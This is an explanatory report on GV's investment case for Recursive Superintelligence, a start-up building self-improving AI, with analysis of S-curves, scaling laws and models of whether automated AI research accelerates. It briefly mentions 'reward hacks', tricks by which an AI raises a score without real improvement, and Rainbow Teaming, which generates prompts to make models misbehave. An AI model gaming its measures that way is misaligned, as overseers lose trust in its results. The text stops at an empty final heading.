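# GV's investment thesis for Recursive Superintelligence: self-improving AI as a new S-curve

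## What GV argued in May 2026, and the terms it used

Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) is an AI company that came out of stealth on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding. It aims to achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI researches how to make AI better, applies the results to itself, and so becomes better at the research. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the round with the American firm Greycroft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, and the round valued the company at $4.65 billion. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) reported that Recursive was a few months old and had fewer than 30 staff.

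GV explained the investment in a short post on its website, *Recursive Superintelligence*. The post has no byline or date, and the GV news page that features it has neither. GV began in 2009 as Google Ventures and manages more than $10 billion. Alphabet is its only investor, but GV calls itself "non-strategic", meaning that it chooses companies independently of Alphabet, and says it is free to back Alphabet's direct competitors. The post is therefore a venture firm's case for one of its holdings, separate from the plans of Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

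Recursive describes what it is building as "AI that conducts experiments on how to safely improve itself". The phrase comes from Amazon's later press release about a cloud-computing contract, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). At launch the company said these experiments would cover the system's own code, the infrastructure for training and running it, and its scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It did not say which machine-learning methods it would use. Ricursive Intelligence, which applies AI to chip design, is a different company.

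### The post in six claims

GV's argument takes up about a page. In the order of the post, with the plan for the other sciences last, it comes to this:

1. Pretraining works, but AI needs something besides it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, and GV credits it with "massive capabilities". For "true reasoning and scientific discovery", however, the industry has to explore "orthogonal S-curves".
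2. AI can now work on itself. GV calls this the core of the thesis: "AI is code, and now AI can code." Put the two together and the self-improvement loop "can be closed".
3. An open-ended system is the way to close it. Engineers now design each optimisation by hand. Recursive's system would run the experiments instead, and would learn to find its own limitations, write its own benchmarks (the tests that score a system) and rewrite its own codebase.
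4. Biology shows that this is possible. Evolution produced a human brain that runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a light bulb uses. Aircraft outfly birds because people understood aerodynamics, and GV expects an understanding of intelligence to yield machines that outthink people.
5. This team can do it. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, leads seven co-founders, and GV lists work that they and their staff have behind them.
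6. AI research comes first, then the other sciences. The initial goal is a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". After that, GV expects the company to turn its "Eureka machine" to drugs, battery chemistry and fusion.

GV cites several of the team's earlier projects. The Vision Transformer is a 2020 design for image-recognition networks, and co-founder Alexey Dosovitskiy was one of its authors. Rainbow Teaming generates many different prompts meant to make a model misbehave. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, co-founder Jeff Clune lists it among earlier work by people now at Recursive on automatically finding failures in leading models, which helps to patch them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding program that edits its own source code. Clune wrote the paper on it with four people who now work at Recursive, and it is the cited project closest to what the company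 proposes to build.

Much of the post follows the founders' pitch. Socher gave the line about AI and code almost word for word to the New York Times, in a story that The Star ran as *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), and added, "The ingredients are there." In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a talk of 1 July, Socher (2026) dated the "now" in that line to the previous six to eight months, when models became able to write code over much longer stretches of work. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026) gave the figure of 50,000 PhDs as "50,000 doctors", which wrongly suggests medical doctors.

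### The terms

A language model starts as billions of random numbers called weights. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next piece of a very large body of text and code from what came before. Given the words "The capital of France is", an untrained model gives "Paris" no better odds than any other word. The program compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "Paris" becomes more probable next time. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue most kinds of text, including computer programs. GV's "standard laws of pre-training" are presumably the scaling laws, fitted formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow.

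Reasoning training comes after pretraining and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour to make it more likely. If the problem is 17 times 24, the model writes out several attempts, a checker rewards those that end in 408, and the update makes the model more likely to work that way again. This requires a way to check the answer, but not a worked solution. By May 2026 the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) all used this kind of training. GV does not mention it, although "true reasoning" is one of the two things for which it wants a complement to pretraining.

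Open-ended search is the least familiar of GV's ideas. Der Spiegel (2026) contrasts it with an ordinary algorithm, which receives a problem, computes a result and waits for the next input. An open-ended algorithm keeps producing new and different solutions, stores them and builds on them, with no fixed final goal. Amplify Partners, another investor in the company, gives an example in *Announcing our investment in Recursive Super Intelligence*. The algorithm POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers while training the walkers, and it keeps many pairs of course and walker going at once. When a walker from one course does better on another course than the walker already there, POET copies it across. This let POET solve many courses that could not be solved by training on them directly, because the useful skill had developed on a different course.

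The field of open-endedness gets its name from the fact that nobody fixes where the search should end. The New York Times described it as building software that can run for days, months or years in pursuit of goals that researchers set, which covers the long running times but omits the lack of a fixed end. GV's version still has a direction, since the system is supposed to become more capable. But the measure of capability stays open, because a system that writes its own benchmarks has no final test to pass.

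Automated AI research means AI that proposes, runs and judges experiments on AI systems. Socher's talk describes a cycle in which the system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, validates the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. Validation checks for lucky runs and for "reward hacks", which are tricks that raise the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, a program might try to improve a toy chat model that trains in five minutes. It changes a few lines of the training code, trains the model, checks the prediction error, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

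Whether that already counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on the definition. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* defines it as AI that can automatically create better versions of itself, and Der Spiegel describes a model that programs a more powerful copy, which in turn programs a more powerful one. Socher's definition is stricter. He says true RSI requires a system that recognises its own shortcomings, has access to everything that produced it, from pretraining to scaffold, and updates all of this in its next version. The toy chat model fails that test because it improves while the program doing the research does not change. The process would become recursive if a trick found on the toy model were used to train the research program's successor, and the successor then found further tricks sooner. GV's post does not draw this distinction,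 although its phrase about closing the loop only makes sense for the recursive case.

GV also uses the term "orthogonal S-curves" without defining it. An S-curve is growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off towards a ceiling. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and engineers use the word loosely for things that vary independently. The most natural reading is a source of progress that does not depend on pretraining. GV's verb "complement" fits this reading because it suggests a second curve that adds to the first. Socher's definition of RSI makes this independence less certain, because a system with access to its own pretraining could improve that pretraining too, and the two curves would then rise together.

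Socher also applies the S-curve to the whole economy. A slide in the July talk adapts a chart by the economist Robin Hanson, in which world output grows in successive waves, from hunting and farming to the Industrial Revolution, and adds RSI as the next wave. This chart tracks economic output, whereas GV's curves track what AI can do, so pretraining could flatten with no visible effect on world output for years.

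### How the claims depend on one another

GV's announcement leaves the reader to supply most of the links between its claims. The remark about S-curves gives a motive for funding another route, since there would be less reason to do so if pretraining alone could deliver reasoning and discovery. But it does not identify that route, so the argument about code has to. Either could be right without the other. Pretraining might level off and self-improvement might also fail, or self-improvement might succeed while pretraining is still producing gains.

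The slogan "AI is code" leaves out several steps needed for a closed loop. People write the scaffold and the program that trains a model, but the weights, where most of the model's ability resides, come from running the training program on a great deal of data and hardware. An AI that can code can edit the program, but it must then pay for a training run, or for a small and cheap substitute, to learn whether the edit helped. It also has to choose which edits to try and distinguish real gains from flukes. GV describes a system that addresses these needs by finding its own limitations and writing its own benchmarks, so the slogan depends heavily on that design. The loop also requires each improved version to be better at making improvements, not just at other tasks, a condition the post leaves implicit.

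GV's thesis depends less on the argument from biology. If that argument failed, an AI could still rewrite its own code, but there would be one less reason to think that the ceiling is high and that an open-ended process can get near it. GV's two comparisons also support different approaches. Evolution produced the brain through variation and selection, without any theory of intelligence, which is a precedent for open-ended search. The aircraft is a precedent for engineering from understood principles. Recursive's system might work by trying a great many changes or by discovering why some of them help, and GV does not say which it expects.

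The promise about other sciences depends on nearly everything before it, and also on the skill carrying over from one field to another. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-founder who came from Google DeepMind, explains the ambition with an idea from the writer Stanisław Lem. As The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* summarises it, knowledge eventually grows too fast for people to keep up with or integrate, and Recursive wants to get past this "information barrier" by automating the scientific method. Socher expects the skill to carry over because he thinks the same cycle of ideas, implementation and validation drives almost every field. Yet besides code, the Eureka machine in the July talk needs a store of existing knowledge, measurements of the world, simulations and, at the end, physical laboratories. A drug trial, unlike an experiment on a language model, does not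 run entirely inside a data centre. Socher told the New York Times that building the technology would take years.

GV's claims about the limits of pretraining, AI's ability to work on its own code and the lessons of biology do not depend on Recursive. The claim about the team concerns only the company. The open-ended design and the plan to start with AI research involve both kinds of claim, because each describes what Recursive intends to do and assumes that the approach would work for anyone who tried it. An investor needs both kinds to be true, because if AI can improve itself, any laboratory with good enough coding models and enough computing power could try to make it do so. The Star named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies already pursuing the same goal.

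## Why growth levels off or speeds up: S-curves and research feedback before 2026

GV's S-curves come from business strategy. Richard Foster, a director at McKinsey, popularized them in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), where he plotted a technology's performance against the money and effort spent on it. Early spending improves performance little because nobody yet knows what works. Each dollar achieves more as knowledge accumulates, until the technology nears a physical limit and further spending achieves almost nothing. Foster concluded that a firm near the top of one curve should move to the next technology early, even if the new one still performs worse. GV gives the AI industry much the same advice, treating pretraining as the established curve.

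Foster's horizontal axis is effort, but most people who now talk about S-curves have calendar time in mind. On a chart against time, a technology's curve flattens both when it reaches its limit and when people stop working on it. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found signs of the second cause in the history of disk drives. In the first of two papers from 1992, he showed that individual components improved along S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different points for different firms. Some firms got far more out of an old component than rivals who had given it up. Firms that predicted a plateau could therefore cause it by moving their effort elsewhere. Those that switched early to new components gained no advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

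*Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (Christensen, 1992) showed that newcomers did better when the change concerned a product's architecture, meaning the way its components fit together. If self-improvement is a component that any laboratory can add to its existing models, the disk-drive record suggests that incumbents have the advantage. If it requires a laboratory to organise its research differently from the ground up, a start-up has a better chance. However, one industry's history is weak evidence for either conclusion.

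The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the theory more broadly in 2005. In the standard account, a new technology starts below the old one, follows an S-shaped path, crosses the old one once and ends above it. Part of the support for this was circular, because researchers had defined a radical new technology as one that overtakes its predecessor. Sood and Tellis instead defined technologies by the scientific principle they use, and traced the performance of 14 of them in four markets. Most improved in steps, with long periods of no progress followed by sharp jumps, rather than along a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies crossed several times or never. In lighting, gas discharge stagnated for many years and fell behind arc discharge, then regained the lead after a large improvement almost 20 years later.

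Gas discharge stalled and then improved again, so an investor who called it finished during the stall would have been wrong, despite having good reason. Claims that pretraining has levelled off call for the same caution, because predicting whether progress will resume after a plateau requires knowing the underlying limit.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. If y is performance, y₀ its starting value, g the growth rate and K the ceiling, then after a time t

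y(t) = K / (1 + ((K − y₀) / y₀) × e^(−gt))

The quantity y grows at the rate g × y × (1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is a small fraction of K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when y reaches half of K, then slows.

Two curves start at 4.7 with a growth rate of 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The last column shows exponential growth with no ceiling.

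| Steps after the start | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 86.6 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 412 | 698 |

After one step, the readings differ by only about 7% even though the ceilings differ tenfold, and 7% is within the error of most measures of AI performance. The growth rate is also unknown in advance, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 1.08 also reads 12.7 after one step. The data begin to separate the cases only once the lower curve has visibly bent, which is too late for an investor who wanted to get in early. This is as true of the new curve as of the old one, so fast early progress in self-improving AI would not be evidence that its ceiling is high.

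A series of S-curves can also add up to steady growth. Suppose a new technology arrives every five years, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each one levels off, but the total keeps rising about tenfold every five years, with some fluctuation. This is the hopeful version of GV's picture, and it requires that new technologies arrive on time and have high enough ceilings. If each new curve had only the same ceiling as the last, the total would rise in a straight line and its percentage growth would shrink. The overall trend can therefore stay smooth even when any one of its sources has run out.

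### Scaling laws are not S-curves

Pretraining fits the S-curve picture less well than GV's wording suggests. A scaling law has the form

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's prediction error, C the computing power used in training, L₀ the error that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. This is a power law. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computing cuts the removable part of the error by about 11%, whether it is the first such increase or the tenth. Halving the removable error takes about a million times as much computing. Returns diminish from the very beginning, and there is no slow start, no steepest point and no bend after which the method is finished. If computing grows at a constant percentage each year, the removable error also falls at a constant percentage. Progress along a scaling law can still slow down over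 time, because companies run short of chips, money or data, but that is a different event from a technology reaching its physical limit.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, and this can happen even when the model improves at a steady pace. Suppose a test consists of 20-step problems, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. If the model's error rate per step halves with each generation, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.6%, its score rises from almost zero to 1%, 12%, 36%, 60%, 78% and 88%. The score stays near zero at first, climbs quickly, then levels off because it can't exceed 100%, even though the error rate keeps halving.

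The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the AI trend-tracking organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by putting many benchmarks on a common scale, so that harder tests can measure progress after models reach top scores on easier ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index has risen by a nearly constant amount each time training compute was multiplied by the same factor, across many orders of magnitude. The paper adds that the estimates need updating for models released after 2024. Up to then at least, the measured relation between compute and capability showed little sign of levelling off as an S-curve does.

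### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

GV's word "orthogonal" could describe three different relations between self-improvement and pretraining, which predict different things.

Self-improvement could multiply the gains from pretraining. If pretraining makes a system three times as good by some measure and a better scaffold makes it twice as good, together they make it six times as good, and the scaffold still doubles performance if pretraining stalls. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, say in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that existing techniques combine this way, with better training algorithms multiplying the gains from improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds. They cite an analysis in which a single post-training innovation was often worth more than a fivefold increase in training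 compute within a particular domain.

The new method could also be a successor to pretraining, as Foster's theory would suggest. It would start out worse than pretraining, then overtake it and make it unnecessary. The design of Recursive's system is evidence against this, because the system that is supposed to rewrite its own code is built on a language model that learned to code largely in pretraining.

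Self-improving AI could instead be an accelerator that makes every other curve rise faster, including pretraining. Better chip code, training data and architectures would all arrive sooner. GV's talk of closing the loop implies an accelerator.

The test for a multiplier is to apply the same method to several generations of pretrained models. The gains multiply if the method yields the same proportional gain on each generation. If the gain shrinks as the models get better, the method was compensating for weaknesses that pretraining would have removed anyway, so it is not usefully orthogonal to pretraining. The evidence for a successor would be that systems with little pretraining matched the best models and further pretraining stopped helping. For an accelerator, the time between improvements would have to shrink while researchers and computing power stayed constant, including for parts of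 the system that the AI had not been told to work on. It is hard to hold those inputs constant, because AI companies have been buying more chips and hiring more people every year, and either could speed up progress without any feedback.

AI tools might make research three times as fast and then leave it at that speed. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than research problems get harder.

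### A model of research that feeds back on itself

Eth and Davidson illustrate the race with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the difficulty less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

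The general form comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given quantity of computing yields. R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 52% instead of 100%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 29% with the same researchers.

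The returns to research, r = λ/β, measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort R is proportional to efficiency A, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93 times, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about 45 months, and the formula reaches infinity after seven and a half years. Raising β to 0.75 lowers r to 0.8, and each doubling then takes 2^0.15, or about 1.11 times, as long as the one before. With the same six-month start, the thousandfold gain takes about 100 months, and the formula never reaches infinity.

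Three doublings take about 17 months in the accelerating case and 20 in the slowing one, so, as with the logistic curve, someone watching the first year or two could hardly tell which path the technology was on. A slowing loop can still bring a great deal of progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if software efficiency were doubling every month when full automation arrived, even an r of 0.7 would give about a thirtyfold improvement within a year.

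In their calculation, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r is 0.7 and 37% less time when r is 3. These figures leave out duplicated work. Accounting for it with a λ of 0.6 changes them to about 20% longer and 24% less time. Duplication makes both the slowdown and the acceleration gentler, but whether growth slows or speeds up depends only on r.

### Estimates of the returns to research

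Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because the formula should also hold while people do the work. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each update adds to its playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly but not clearly below the threshold of 1. The central estimates for four other kinds of software were above 1, but they are much less certain because the researchers had only a single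 average growth rate for efficiency and a count of people publishing papers in each field. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.3, which suggests that software is an unusually productive field for research.

Eth and Davidson started from the same figures and revised them upwards. They reasoned that gains from scaffolds and faster inference might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which efficiency measures miss, might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while hardware was growing and their scenario holds hardware fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and they are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and the threshold.

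In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r. They first measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which gave a central estimate above 1 for language models, higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. But language models also borrowed ideas from other fields, so this count misses some of the effort behind them. The second method used OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. With efficiency improving threefold a year, this gives an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also drew on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs grew more slowly, in which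 case the true r would be higher.

Two papers from autumn 2026 extend the model by examining how much a more capable AI adds to research. Most earlier work treated better AI as more copies of the same researcher. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from a more capable model, and the extra capability from more efficient software. The product has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They put the returns to research at about 1, because both efficiency and effort seemed to triple each year. Given their figure for the capability gained from more efficient software, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

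For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the fourfold gain comes to about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also expect the effect per point to be increasing, and an average over the whole period would hide any recent rise.

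In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI distinguishes AI's efficiency from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Tadepalli shows that both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If only efficiency improves, the number of AI researchers keeps growing, but the tasks that still need a person limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, so each gets less. The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). About half (49%) of simulations that drew values from these ranges ended in self-sustaining acceleration.

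| What the researchers studied | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess program | 0.83 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI figures in Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI figures in Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Epoch AI figures in Eth and Davidson |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI figures in Eth and Davidson |
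| OpenAI, 2022 to 2025 | about 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Frontier AI companies | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language models, efficiency only | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Tadepalli |

Several of these figures rest on the same estimate that language-model efficiency triples each year, so their clustering around 1 is less informative than it looks. Other estimates range from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scales, to tenfold for all of a model's software. If research effort triples annually, r is 0.83 at the low estimate and 2.1 at the high one. In Tadepalli's simulations, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much compute they use to train their models.

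### Whether compute for experiments holds the loop back

All of this assumes that a larger AI workforce can turn its ideas into results. Testing an idea about training requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If the number of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

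How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is near zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and extra researchers without extra chips add nothing. When it is well above 1, enough planning can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on research compute and wages. In their basic model the two inputs were strong substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity fell to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive.

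Ho and Whitfill worked out an intermediate case in which extra researchers always help somewhat but have only a third of the weight in research effort. Doubling the AI workforce then raises effort by 26%, and the effective r is a third of the original estimate. This puts all their figures below 1, including those that had been well above it. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out compute for experiments, so it applies only if a shortage of that compute does not limit progress.

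Eth and Davidson offer several replies:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can experiment on small models and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.
- A large AI workforce could design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the result is clear.
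- Research could move towards scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

The reply about cheaper experiments holds only if useful experiments stay the same size. A model that once needed a data centre might train on a laptop, but by then it is no longer a frontier model, and tests at the new frontier may be as expensive as before. Extrapolating from small models has a similar limit. The GPT-4 result shows that developers could predict how a known method behaves at larger scale, but a new method may look useless on a small model and work well only on a large one, or the reverse. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds faster algorithmic progress at large scales than at small ones, 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. That could mean good algorithms need large amounts of compute, or only that developers looked for algorithms suited to the scale they were working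 at. The reply about scaffolds seems the safest for a company with few chips, but relying on it limits what the loop can improve.

Training time is a separate obstacle. If each generation needs months of training before it can start work on the next, new generations cannot arrive faster than that. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, which seems right as long as large efficiency gains continue.

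Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the compute question by experiment. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how many improvements they find, or check how often methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. Only the few companies that can afford a frontier training run could do these tests at full scale.

Even if r starts above 1, it must fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. Self-improvement would then follow its own S-curve, with a steeper middle. A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. Early progress would do little to test that assumption, for the reason given in the logistic example.

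Parts of the system may reach their limits much sooner. Suppose that two steps each take half of the computing, and AI learns to speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it infinitely efficient only doubles the system's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI cannot improve. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in the code that runs a model on its chips, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. Chip code also has an especially low ceiling. If it already reaches half of the hardware's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

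## 2020 to 2025: pretraining slows and reasoning training becomes a second source of progress

### What the scaling laws predicted

From 2020, companies could estimate how much a larger model would improve before they paid to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), trained on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Loss is a model's prediction error on text it has not seen, calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives that token a probability of 13.5%.

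Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, and that the shape of the network hardly mattered. The exponent for compute was 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They saw no levelling off in their data but expected it eventually, because text can't be predicted perfectly. Their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers guessed that a model of that size might have learned everything it reliably could from text.

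That guess depended on their advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier experiments had used the same training schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than necessary.

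Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

Their formula separates the effects of model size and text:

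L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and L₀ the floor that no amount of compute removes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are L₀ = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula then gives:

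| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 2.7% and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. But part of the loss can't be removed by any model, and the rest shrinks by a third. Halving the removable part takes about 50 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it would take a million times. Kaplan and colleagues got such a small exponent partly because they fitted the whole loss, including the part that can't be removed.

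A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability, as it did with Chinchilla, whose loss was only 1.3% below Gopher's according to the formula. The scaling laws forecast loss rather than ability, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss could hide qualitative changes in what models can do. The formula's floor for loss is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues' correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, a shift more than twice as large as the gain from ten times the compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it. Companies had good reason to expect some gain from a larger run, but the laws did not establish how much further such gains could go.

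### Why many thought pretraining was flattening

Following the DeepMind recipe requires a great deal of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives one estimate of 292 trillion tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, focused on the shortage of data in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters. The Decoder reported that he compared data to fossil fuels and said, "we have but one internet." His argument is about the supply of data and does not imply that the scaling law fails.

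Headlines that autumn went further and declared scaling dead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, amid reports that companies no longer saw sufficient returns from larger pretraining runs. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, and many observers found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

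The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the milder verdict that pretraining was still producing gains. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, GPT-4.5 has 137.6 points, more than any earlier model without reasoning training and about two points above the trend line for such models. That is still well below the 142.7 points of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. A trend over time also can't show whether the gains from pretraining were worth the extra compute.

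GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each previous whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI roughly estimated that GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as the original GPT-4. These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company had redirected its compute.

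Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said AI was moving from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research" because more compute and data no longer guaranteed progress, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*. By then he ran Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion to pursue a new approach, so he, like GV, had a financial interest in the view that the established method needed a complement.

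### Rival explanations for the slowdown

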